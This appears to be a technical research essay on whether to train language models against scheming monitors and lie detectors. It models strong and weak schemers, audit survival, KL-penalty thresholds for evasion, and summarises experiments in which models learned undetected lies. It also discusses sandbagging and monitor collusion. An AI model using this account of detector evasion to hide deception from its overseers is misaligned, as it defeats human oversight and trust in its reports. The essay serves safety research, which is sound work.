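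The rule has an exception because *w* is a share of checkpoints, not episodes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 flagged episodes. If they all come from one checkpoint out of ten, *w* is about 0.1 and the threshold is low, but training still has 1,000 examples to generalize from. The author thinks training might well favour alignment in that case. If the episodes come from six checkpoints out of ten, the threshold is 3, and training would probably turn some of those six into strong schemers, even though the examples are more varied.

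The exception holds only for deciding how to run the next training run, not for repairing the guilty checkpoint. The developer already knows that this checkpoint is a weak schemer, so *w* is 1, *a* is 0, and no finite *R* meets the condition. Repair can only raise its chance of being a strong schemer, which starts at zero. The developer would instead have to ask whether the repaired model is safer than one produced by starting again.

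### Imperfect filters

A perfect filter sits awkwardly with the definition of a weak schemer, which includes any model that the monitor detects even occasionally. Suppose instead that auditing one episode catches a policy with probability *d*, that one catch is enough for training to eliminate the policy, and that audits succeed or fail independently. Then the policy survives *n* audits with probability

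(1 − *d*)ⁿ

| Chance of a catch per audited episode | Survives 100 audits | Audits needed to halve its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 6,931 |

After 100 audits, a policy with a 5% chance of being caught each time has almost certainly been caught and removed, while one with a 0.1% chance has probably never been caught. A developer would call the first a weak schemer and the second a strong one, but they differ only in degree. The difference may come from how often they misbehave rather than how well they hide it. If the detector flags 5% of misbehaviour, a policy that misbehaves in every episode has a 5% chance of being caught in each audit, and one whose misbehaviour is just as easy to detect but happens in only one episode out of 50 has a 0.1% chance. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*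 expects the border between the two classes to be fuzzy in practice, depending on effort, clues and luck.

With these two survival rates, the example with priors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 changes over the course of training.

| Audits | Aligned | Caught 5% of the time | Caught 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 47% | 13% |
| 100 | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
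| 3,000 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

The stealthier schemer becomes more likely as long as there are clumsier ones to eliminate, and then becomes less likely. A developer who stops after 100 audits, when flags have almost disappeared, stops near the point where a stealthy schemer is most likely.

This version also shows one way *R* could exceed 1. Aligned models survive every audit, so after *n* audits *R* is 1/(1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the stealthier schemer's chance of being caught in each audit. *R* reaches the required value of 3 after about 1,100 audits, when the stealthier schemer has fallen back to its starting share of 10%. If *d* were 0.01%, this would take about 11,000 audits, and if *d* were zero, *R* would stay at 1.

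These figures assume that *d* stays constant during training, which the probes in the experiments by Wong and colleagues did not manage. They also assume that audits never wrongly flag an aligned model. If a wrong flag eliminates an aligned model with probability *f* per audit, then

*R* = [(1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)]ⁿ

When *f* is larger than *d*, every extra audit lowers *R*. With *f* = 0.002 and *d* = 0.001, *R* falls to 0.37 after 1,000 audits.

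### How many corrections it takes

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a system learns to act as a demonstrator would, and in that setting it is possible to prove theorems. The learner reweights hypotheses about the demonstrator much as the selection model reweights policies. Some hypotheses might be treacherous, meaning that they predict the demonstrator correctly until some moment and then predict something else. Like a strong schemer, a treacherous hypothesis keeps its weight until that moment.

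The number of mistakes the learner makes before the true hypothesis prevails depends on how it uses the weights. A full Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses. A minimum description length (MDL) learner needs less computation because it follows only the most probable one. If the true hypothesis has prior weight *p*, the Bayesian learner's total expected squared error is at most ln(1/*p*), a result that *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* credits to Ray Solomonoff. The MDL learner's bound grows in proportion to 1/*p*, and *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives an example showing that this bound can't be improved in general.

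| Extra bits needed to specify the truth | 1/*p* | ln(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 69 |

The gap comes from hypotheses that go wrong one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, one true and 999 treacherous, and that each treacherous one goes wrong at its own moment. A learner that follows one hypothesis may be unlucky enough to follow each treacherous one just as it fails, and then it makes 999 mistakes. The Bayesian learner gives the wrong prediction a weight of only 1/1,000 at the first failure, 1/999 at the second and so on. The probability it assigns to the whole correct sequence is

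999/1,000 × 998/999 × ... × 1/2 = 1/1,000

which is the prior weight of the truth. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and this is where the logarithmic bound comes from.

An average over hypotheses can still give a disastrous action a small probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious imitator. It considers the few most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. So it mostly asks when the top hypotheses disagree, and otherwise acts by itself. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, it would ask at all 999 moments of disagreement.

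Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rarer over time, but their bound is much worse than either of the two above. It grows with 1/*p* and with 1/α³, where α sets how improbable a hypothesis can be before the imitator ignores it. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true hypothesis is at most α/*p*, so α has to be well below *p* to keep that chance small, and the bound then grows with the fourth power of 1/*p*. They call this a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

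Their toy example suggests that typical cases are far easier. An imitator learns to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the agent it imitates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. With a uniform prior, the theorem's limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is around 10⁵⁰ for this case.

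They explain informally why fewer answers from the demonstrator can be needed in practice than in the worst case. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, one answer eliminates half of them, so ten such answers are enough for 1,000 hypotheses. In the worst case, the hypotheses disagree with the truth one at a time, and each answer eliminates only one.

A caught example is most useful when many bad policies would have misbehaved in the same situation. For example, one well-chosen penalty for copying test answers counts against every policy that does it. Strong schemers are hardest to remove if each waits for a different opportunity, because each penalty then counts against few of them. It isn't obvious that they would spread out like this. Some opportunities are much better than others, which would lead many schemers to the same moments. But if many policies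 defect at once, a learner that checks for disagreement among them will ask for help, so a capable schemer has a reason to choose a moment that others overlook.

The logarithmic bound also assumes that the learner receives the right answer after every prediction. Cohen and colleagues point out that their imitator observes the demonstrator's action only when it queries the demonstrator. Similarly, a developer can find out that a policy misbehaved only by auditing the episode. If treacherous policies have 100 bits more prior weight than the honest one and must be eliminated one by one, no feasible number of audits would be enough.

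### Can anyone estimate *R*?

The paper on the three-class model suggests estimating *R* by building several monitors with unrelated blind spots, training against some and testing with the others. In an example with invented numbers, monitor 1 catches 60 of 100 models trained without any monitor. Monitor 2 catches 8 of the remaining 40, and these 8 stand in for strong schemers. The 32 that pass both count as aligned, so *Q* is 32/8 = 4. The developer then trains another 100 models against monitor 1 only, and monitor 2 catches 5 of them, so *Q* is 95/5 = 19. *R* is 19/4 = 4.75, above the threshold of 1 + 60/32 = 2.9, and the share of strong schemers has fallen from 8% to 5%.

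This method wrongly counts a schemer that fools both monitors as aligned. One commenter on the post doubted that anyone can currently find enough uncorrelated monitors. Experiments by Wong and colleagues support this doubt, because their judges made many of the same mistakes. Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* describes a related problem. Developers can't train an AI overseer to improve without some independent knowledge of which behaviour is good and which is scheming, so they end up grading each grader with another grader.

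Another commenter noted that researchers cannot knowingly build a strong schemer to experiment on, since any schemer they can recognise is by definition weak. But the classes are relative to a monitor, so researchers can still train against a deliberately poor monitor and measure the results with a better one. Those results may not carry over to schemers that evade the best monitor available.

It is also unclear how much training on a few caught cases can change a model. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests collecting examples of an AI cheating for reward, training on them and measuring how much the general tendency to cheat declines. If reducing that tendency takes a very large number of examples, there is less reason to hope that developers could train away scheming, which they would probably catch only a few times.

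The author accepts most of this, and says the framework replaces a guess about whether to train against a monitor with a guess about how well the training will generalize. The author considers that progress, which seems fair because the formula shows why a modest amount of generalization isn't enough. However, a company couldn't carry out the calculation today.

### Restarting instead of training

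A commenter on the post described a way to get a nearly perfect filter. Whenever the monitor detects scheming, the developer discards the model and retrains from the start or from the last point known to be clean. If the runs are independent, the result matches the first formula exactly. With the priors above, 40% of runs pass the monitor, so the developer needs 2.5 runs on average. The model that passes has a 75% chance of being aligned and a 25% chance of being a strong schemer.

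The threshold of 3 applies to a developer who would otherwise deploy whatever the training run produced, including weak schemers, and rely on the monitor to contain them. Many developers would refuse to deploy a model that they had caught scheming. Without training against the monitor, such a developer would restart until a checkpoint passed, and 25% of the checkpoints that pass are strong schemers. With training against the monitor, the share is *s*/(*Ra* + *s*), which is lower whenever *R* is above 1. The threshold for this developer is therefore 1, whatever the value of *w*.

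Restarting still has two advantages over training against the monitor. It keeps *R* at 1, whereas training could push *R* well below 1 if the model learns to evade the monitor. It also applies little selection, only about 1.3 bits for a test that 40% of runs pass. Its main drawback is the cost of the discarded training runs, which rises quickly when most runs fail. The guarantee disappears if the developer keeps adjusting the training process until the monitor raises no alarms, because the runs are then no longer independent draws from the same prior.

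### Keeping the monitor as a measuring device

The first objection in the post's comments was that training against a monitor ruins it as an instrument. The commenter would do it only with at least one other trustworthy and independent instrument in reserve, and did not think that current probes and interpretability methods qualified. The commenter also worried about incentives inside companies, because once the model's written reasoning looks clean, it is easy to claim success and hard for anyone to show otherwise.

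The author agrees that a monitor has uses that the formula leaves out, and would sometimes refrain from training even when *R* is high enough. Schemers that the monitor can catch are useful for showing the danger to other companies and governments, and may help estimate how many it can't catch. If weak and strong scheming tend to occur together, a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of checkpoints caught would be a warning that the remaining checkpoints may be scheming too. A developer who has trained weak scheming away no longer gets that warning.

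The author rejects one argument for holding the monitor back from training, that it could instead block harmful actions during deployment. When *R* is above the threshold, training already lowers the chance of a strong schemer and removes the weak schemers that the monitor would have blocked.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to training. It notes that developers already train models on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a human or AI judge, and argues that current models have turned out fairly well aligned as a result. It therefore recommends training on some of the available signals and keeping others strictly for evaluation. The estimate of *R* with two monitors requires the same split.

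### Cases for training anyway

The condition on *R* assumes that weak schemers are harmless. Suppose instead that a weak schemer does a fraction *h* of the harm a strong one does. With the example's priors and *R* = 1, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6*h* without training and 0.25 with it. These are equal at *h* = 0.25, so a developer should train if a weak schemer does more than a quarter of the harm a strong one does, even with no generalization.

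One of the author's exceptions fits this calculation. If a company is about to hand over control to its AI systems, even a weak schemer could cause a catastrophe, so *h* is close to 1 and the company should eliminate as many weak schemers as possible. *Should you train against the monitor?*, a short comment, similarly argues that developers lose nothing by training against the monitor if it no longer provides any safety because people already defer to the AI. Its author expects safety to depend less on monitoring and more on alignment as AI systems become more powerful, and would begin such training gradually. Asked to choose for a single deployed model, the same author gave about a 35% chance that it should have had this training, but said this was not a robust opinion.

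The other exception applies when strong schemers would do less harm. If the company is confident that its safeguards would contain even a strong schemer, it may just want fewer attacks. The example in the original post is an AI monitor that its developers don't trust and that might collude with the systems it watches. If the monitor can't tell test cases from real ones, training against collusion may make it collude only rarely, whatever its motives.

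A commenter added the case of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Each instance does little harm but there may be many, so the commenter saw little use in continuing to observe the same failure and some benefit in removing it, since developers could then rely on the model more for safety research. Under the survival formula, frequent misbehaviour is also the easiest to eliminate, because every audited episode is another chance to catch it.

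## Strength of optimization: how much reward it takes to overturn the prior

To weigh a policy's prior odds against the reward it earns, we need an exchange rate between the two. In the ten-episode example, each point of reward doubled a policy's weight, but the choice of two was arbitrary. If each point had multiplied the weight by 1.1, the detection-sensitive policy's four extra points would have raised its weight by only 46%. A factor of 10 would have raised it 10,000-fold. Developers who train language models with a KL penalty set this kind of rate when they choose the coefficient β.

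### Starting probability times exp(reward/β)

Reinforcement learning by itself maximizes average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this goes wrong for a language model even if the reward is perfect, because the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In practice the model becomes repetitive and less fluent. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

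average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average of ln[π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)] over the trained model's responses *x*, so a response that training has made much more probable adds a lot to the penalty.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response the probability

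π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *r*(*x*) is the reward and *Z* rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for agents that act over many steps.

1. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β ln[π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)] + β ln *Z*.
2. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes π₀ cancel, which leaves β ln *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*).
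3. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(*r*(*x*)/β) as the evidence. Since *Z* is the same for every response, the odds between any two responses change by a simple factor:

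odds after training = odds before × exp(difference in reward / β)

A one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 148 at β = 0.2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The doubling in the ten-episode example corresponds to β = 1.44.

Suppose a model starts out honest 1,000 times as often as it lies, nobody checks its answers, and a lie earns one point more than the truth. After training to the optimum, it lies 0.3% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Lying becomes more likely than honesty when β falls below 1/ln(1,000), or about 0.145. Most of the change happens as β falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

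### Two thresholds for evasion

How far a detector lowers this threshold depends on whether whole policies or single responses compete during training. The thresholds below are calculated from invented inputs (prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for honesty and a gain *g* of 1), not measured in experiments.

If whole policies compete, the honest policy earns an average of 0 and the detection-sensitive policy earns (1 − *d*)*g*. Evasion wins when

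exp((1 − *d*)*g*/β) > 1,000

which rearranges to

β < (1 − *d*)*g* / ln(1,000)

If single responses compete, training can reweight each possible answer to each prompt separately. Suppose the model starts with 1,000 honest answers to a given prompt for every lie, and the detector misses a share 1 − *d* of those lies. The odds of an honest answer against an undetected lie are then 1,000/(1 − *d*) to 1. An undetected lie still earns the full *g*, so evasion wins when

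β < *g* / ln(1,000/(1 − *d*))

The detected lies hardly matter. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 2 multiplies their weight by exp(−20), or about two billionths.

| Detection rate | Threshold, whole policies | Threshold, single responses | Chance of evasion at β = 0.1, whole policies | Chance of evasion at β = 0.1, single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.132 | 13% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.3% | 69% |
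| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.087 | 0.1% | 18% |

The two formulas both give 0.145 at *d* = 0 but diverge quickly as *d* increases. For whole policies, detection lowers the evasive policy's average reward, which is inside the exponential, so cutting the detector's misses tenfold cuts the threshold tenfold. For single responses, a better detector leaves the reward for an undetected lie unchanged and only makes such lies rarer in the starting model. This is equivalent to changing the prior odds, so cutting the misses tenfold only adds ln(10), or 2.3, to the denominator. In this case, a detector that catches 99% of lies has the same effect as a starting model that lies 100 times less often.

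The formulas can also be turned round to give the detection rate needed at a given β.

| β | Detection rate needed, whole policies | Detection rate needed, single responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 31% | 95.5% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 99.9998% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 100% for any practical purpose |

A developer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 can compensate with a moderately better detector if whole policies compete, but no real detector is good enough to compensate if single responses compete.

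The single-response formula assumes that every prompt has some lie the detector would miss. That assumption fails in the company example, where the reviewer catches every attempt to cheat on code and nobody audits the accounts. When the same reasoning is applied to each task separately, evasion never wins on the code, and it wins on the accounts when β is below 0.145. The overall detection rate determines how many tasks are affected, but not whether the agent misbehaves on them.

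The single-response formula is exact for the objective that developers write down, since the KL penalty applies to responses. But Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution under any setting of its parameters. Because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, it may be unable to lie only on the prompts and in the ways that the detector misses. The more its lying and honesty depend on shared habits, the more training resembles a competition between whole policies.

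### More data instead of a smaller β

In the whole-policy formula, the reward is an average per episode. A Bayesian learner would instead count every episode as separate evidence, so an advantage that is small on average would grow with the number of episodes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, work out a theory of this kind. Each policy's weight after *n* episodes is proportional to

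prior weight × exp(−*n*β′ × regret)

where regret is how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best available. Their constant (written β′ here) works the opposite way from the KL coefficient, since a larger value means stronger optimization. The quantity 1/(*n*β′) takes the place of β, so doubling the data has the same effect as halving β. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) draws the same parallel in physical terms, identifying sample size with the inverse of temperature. With little data, many explanations remain plausible, much as a hot system occupies many states.

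In the running example, the detection-sensitive policy has zero regret and the honest policy has a regret of (1 − *d*)*g*. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1 and β′ = 1, the detection-sensitive policy overtakes the honest one after ln(1,000)/(1 − *d*) episodes. That is 14 episodes at a detection rate of 0.5, 69 at 0.9 and 691 at 0.99. For an overseer who errs once in 10,000 cases, the figure Cotra mentioned, the number is about 69,000.

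Elliott and colleagues add a handicap for complexity, meaning how tightly a policy constrains the network's parameters, and the handicap grows with the logarithm of *n*. The preferred policy switches from a simple one with some regret to a complicated one with less regret at a critical amount of data *n*\*, where

*n*\*/ln *n*\* = difference in complexity / difference in regret

If evasion is 5 units more complex than honesty, a figure chosen for illustration, the switch from honesty to evasion comes after about 36, 280 and 4,200 episodes at detection rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. These numbers are rough because the formula is approximate, though it becomes more accurate as *n* grows. For large *n*, a fixed prior matters less than the complexity term, because the prior's contribution stays constant while the complexity term grows.

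Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse that learns to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The network first moved up and left at random wherever the cheese was, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply while estimated complexity rose. An honest policy could be replaced in the same way if it is the simple one and exceptions to honesty take extra structure to learn. But the mouse had no detector to evade, and they say the exact relation between their formula and ordinary training remains an open problem.

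Under a KL penalty, the optimum stays fixed and more training only brings the model closer to it, whereas in the Bayesian version more data keeps adding evidence against honesty. Which description fits depends on whether the penalty is what stops the model from moving further. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. If so, the length of training may matter as much as the chosen value of β.

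### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the detection rate and β in the same experiment. They built a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations in which the assistant knows several facts and a user asks about a sensitive one. For example, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app that has just recommended unsuitable content to children. Each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive answer.

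The setup imitates a developer who can't afford expert labels for everything. Cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth, and expensive labellers recognise lies. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train a probe to detect lies, and sent the answers it flagged to the expensive labellers. They simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed payoffs of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. Relative to a truthful answer, an undetected lie earns +1 and a detected lie earns −2, as in the running example, so the simple break-even detection rate is 1/3. False positives cost the developer money but don't change the model's reward, because a truthful answer earns 1 whether or not the detector flags it.

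The payoffs determine which of the two answers the simulated labeller chooses. The probability of choosing the lie is

exp(lie's payoff) / [exp(lie's payoff) + exp(truth's payoff)]

This gives 73% for an undetected lie, which matches the paper. For a detected lie it gives exp(−1)/[exp(−1) + exp(1)], or 12%, but the paper reports 5%. Getting 5% would require a payoff of about −2 for detected lies, which would lower the break-even rate from 1/3 to 1/4. The later scaling study uses the same payoffs and gives 12%.

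Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on these choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, to score well, and compared two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model writes its own answers during training and gets a score for each. DPO is off-policy and learns only from the existing pairs of answers.

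| Training | Detection rate | Payoff of indiscriminate lying, relative to honesty | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | −0.71 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −1.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −1.46 | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied 22% of the time, mostly when the lie was harmless or the conversation described the assistant as compromised. Under GRPO with the default β of 0.1, the lying rate stayed low at high detection rates but jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 0.7 to 0.75.

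The break-even formula puts the switch at a detection rate of 1/3, so a detector that catches 57% of lies should have been more than enough to deter a model that lied indiscriminately. The model instead learned to tell lies that the detector missed, and almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Many of them still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false positives. This is evasive generalization in the sense used here, although the paper doesn't show whether the model represented the detector.

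DPO produced less deception than GRPO. The paper gives rates under 25% at realistic detection rates. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from FAR.AI, DPO models never lied more than 65% of the time and lied half as often as GRPO models on average. The paper's explanation is that GRPO lets a model explore and find which of its own answers score best, while DPO gives it one fixed pair per prompt. At a detection rate of 82%, a model that copied the labellers' preferences would lie about 23% of the time, while the DPO model lied 15% of the time. Varying β made no significant difference to DPO, and lying stayed below 10% even when β was extremely low.

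Having experts review answers flagged by a detector is also much more efficient than having them review answers at random. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of lies while flagging 5% of truthful answers. For 120,000 answers, finding the 300 lies and reviewing everything flagged takes 18,000 expert labels. If the developer used those labels on random answers, they would catch 15% of lies, which is below the break-even rate, and lying would earn an average reward of 1.55, compared with 1 for telling the truth. (The paper prints 1.475.) Using the detector to choose what to review lowers the average reward for lying to −0.4, provided the model does not learn to evade the detector.

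### How well the formulas fit

The two GRPO runs allow a rough test of the formulas. The odds of a lie fell from 93:7 with the 57% detector to 8:92 with the 95% detector, a factor of about 150. The single-response formula predicts a factor of 0.43/0.05, or 8.6, regardless of the prior odds and β, because only the share of lies the detector misses changes. The whole-policy formula predicts exp(0.38/β), which is 45 at β = 0.1 and would reach 150 at β = 0.076. The whole-policy formula comes much closer, but at β = 0.1 it still underestimates how much the better detector helped. The comparison is loose because the two rates come from 100 prompts each, and the AI judge that identified lies agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If a few of the 8% were truthful answers, the true factor would be larger.

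Both formulas assume that the evasive policy can predict detection perfectly. In the experiment, the model could learn about the detector only through the reward model, which had to infer from noisy choices which lies went unpunished. At high detection rates, its training data contained few undetected lies. A version that Cundy and Gleave trained directly on the payoffs identified about 55% of undetected lies at a detection rate of 70%, but only about 35% at 88% and almost none near 100%. If the reward model can't distinguish undetected lies from detected ones, it gives both a low score, and the gain that the formulas assume disappears.

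The prediction error ε describes this situation better. With these payoffs, the break-even detection rate is 1/(1 + 2ε). Appendix results in the 2025 paper put the switch at a detection rate of about 0.6 with the ordinary reward model (ε of about 1/3) and about 0.75 with the version trained directly on the payoffs (ε of about 1/6). The better-informed reward model therefore raised the detection rate needed for honesty, as a smaller ε predicts. These values of ε ignore β, and Cundy and Gleave doubted that the reward model's recognition rates could explain the whole pattern. Between detection rates of 88% and 70%, recognition improved by a little over half, yet lying rose from about 25% to about 90%.

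### The effect of β

Cundy and Gleave varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, at two detection rates. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, β had a much weaker effect. They concluded that the KL penalty was partly responsible for honesty at 68%, while at 91% the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them.

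A smaller β makes evasion more likely, as both formulas predict. The difference between the two detectors again fits the whole-policy formula better. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1, its threshold falls from 0.046 at a detection rate of 68% to 0.013 at 91%, while the single-response threshold falls only from 0.124 to 0.107. The prior odds are invented, so the match between 0.046 and the observed 0.05 is a coincidence.

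Very low values of β also caused the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. At β = 0.001, every answer followed the same template with a few phrases changed, whereas answers at the default of 0.1 were varied and fluent. A developer who saw such templates would know that optimization had been too strong, but the deception was already widespread at values of β fifty times larger.

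A threshold such as 0.046 isn't a recommended setting, because the number a developer types in as β means different things in different training setups:

- The formulas use the payoffs themselves, but the trained reward model has its own scale. If it spreads its scores twice as widely, the same β allows twice as much departure from the starting model for each point of payoff.
- GRPO normalizes each answer's score against the other answers to the same prompt. A large gap in reward and a small one can therefore produce updates of similar size.
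- Some implementations compute the KL penalty for a whole answer and others compute it for each token (a word or part of a word). Cundy and Gleave used whole answers. For an answer of 100 tokens, averaging over tokens makes the penalty 100 times smaller.
- Training can stop before the model reaches the optimum. Cundy and Gleave trained for 150,000 episodes and added a small bonus for varied answers, which the formulas leave out.

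The starting model also matters. Cundy and Gleave measured departures from a model they had already fine-tuned on the labellers' preferred answers. That model did not lie at a substantial rate, but even if it lied only 1% of the time, the single-response formula would give a threshold of β = 0.13 for a 95% detector. They used a β of 0.1, at which the formula predicts that most responses will be lies, but the measured rate was 8%.

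Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance for choosing settings in real training. They also say it needs further development to explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments.

### Larger models

A fixed β produces different amounts of drift in models of different sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) therefore adjusted β continuously during training to keep the drift, measured as KL divergence, close to 0.15. They repeated the lie-detector experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion, using CISPO, a variant of GRPO.

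With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust at detection rates of 80% and above and weaker below that, though the largest model had only one run per condition. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend at high detection rates. Undetected deception was measured with the same evaluation threshold for every run, so these percentages are not the share of lies that the training detector missed. In the 2025 study, the same threshold value caught only about 80% of lies.

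Larger models make better detectors because their activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, but larger reward models also learn faster which lies go unpunished. To measure the second effect, Hollinsworth and colleagues recorded how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. At detection rates of 80% and below, larger reward models did this more often. At higher rates, size made no significant difference.

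They then looked for what best predicted each trained model's rate of undetected deception. The reward model's preference for undetected lies and how often the starting model already told them both mattered. In twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, they could not distinguish the sizes of the two effects. These two quantities are the terms of the exponential rule, in which the log odds after training equal the log odds before training plus the reward advantage divided by β. Larger starting models lied less, which offset their reward models' greater preference for lies. The evidence is correlational, and some sets were small enough to miss a real difference between the two effects.

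Fixing the drift makes the starting model especially important. Suppose the limit of 0.15 applies to whole answers. A model that starts out telling undetected lies in 1 of 10,000 answers could then reach a rate of only about 3%, however much reward lies earned. A model that starts at 20% could reach about 44%. If the limit applied to each token instead, an answer of 100 tokens would have a total allowance of 15, and the first model could lie every time, since that would use only ln(10,000), or 9.2. These figures follow from the definition of KL divergence. A low rate of deception under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector would perform under stronger optimization. The researchers say their limit may be smaller than the drift in very aggressive training runs, although it is twice the 0.075 reported for the final run of one recent open model.

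### When the detector meets unfamiliar data

The 2026 study also tested detectors trained on different data from the conversations they judged. This hardly changed the rate of undetected deception at high detection rates, but it raised the false positive rate. At a 90% detection rate, detectors trained on the same kind of conversations flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters. Detectors trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, flagged over 30% of truthful answers from the Qwen models at the same detection rate. In another test, the detector was trained on answers written by other AI systems and then applied to answers in the trained model's own style. It flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at high detection rates.

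In the standard setup, false positives waste expert labour without affecting the model's incentives. Both studies also tested SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper variant that removes the experts and gives every flagged answer a payoff of −1, truthful or not. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, lying seemed to rise again at detection rates of 90% to 100%, where false positives became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of truthful answers.

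False positives might do so little harm because, in the single-response formula, a model that can shift its probability towards truthful answers that pass the detector loses only the flagged half of its honest answers. This halves the prior odds and raises the threshold for evasion at *d* = 0.99 from 0.087 to 0.092. For whole policies, if honest answers cannot avoid the flags, the same false positive rate doubles the threshold, because the advantage of evasion is (1 − *d*)(*g* + *fP*), but the threshold is still only 0.003. Many false positives therefore do little harm in either version if the detector catches 99% of lies.

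### Detectors inside the training loop

Cundy and Gleave, like the later team, used the detector only to label data, so it influenced the model only through the reward model. Wong and colleagues put a detector directly into reinforcement learning, which gives the model much more immediate feedback about what escapes a penalty. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models directly against probes for deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that this could lead to evasion, but that a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the probe's penalty prevented it.

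The exponential rule predicts the KL result. The result on penalty size is harder to fit to the rule, because the penalty matters only if the policy sometimes misjudges the detector. At a detection rate of 0.9 and an ε of 5%, raising *P* from 2 to 10 turns the detection-sensitive policy's advantage of 0.01 into a loss of 0.35. If the honest policy also starts with better odds, no value of β lets the detection-sensitive policy overtake it.

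A heavier penalty also gives the model more reason to predict the detector, which fits the slight rise in evasion that Wong and colleagues saw. Early in training, when the model often misjudges the detector, the punishment for mistakes has a larger effect than this incentive. If ε then falls faster than *P* rises, evasion becomes advantageous again. A strong KL penalty makes that less likely, since learning to predict the detector also requires the model to move away from its starting policy.

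## Which policy training reaches first

The exponential rule gives the mix of responses at which training would settle if it ran long enough. It doesn't predict how long that takes or whether the model ever produces the best-scoring behaviour during training, and reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour the model produces.

Suppose a run makes eight attempts per training step, and the starting model tries some evasive trick once in 10,000 attempts. After 120 steps, or 960 attempts, the chance that the trick has appeared at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁶⁰, about 9%. After 360 steps it is 25%. About three in four runs would still not have produced the trick, so they would look honest no matter how much reward the trick would have received.

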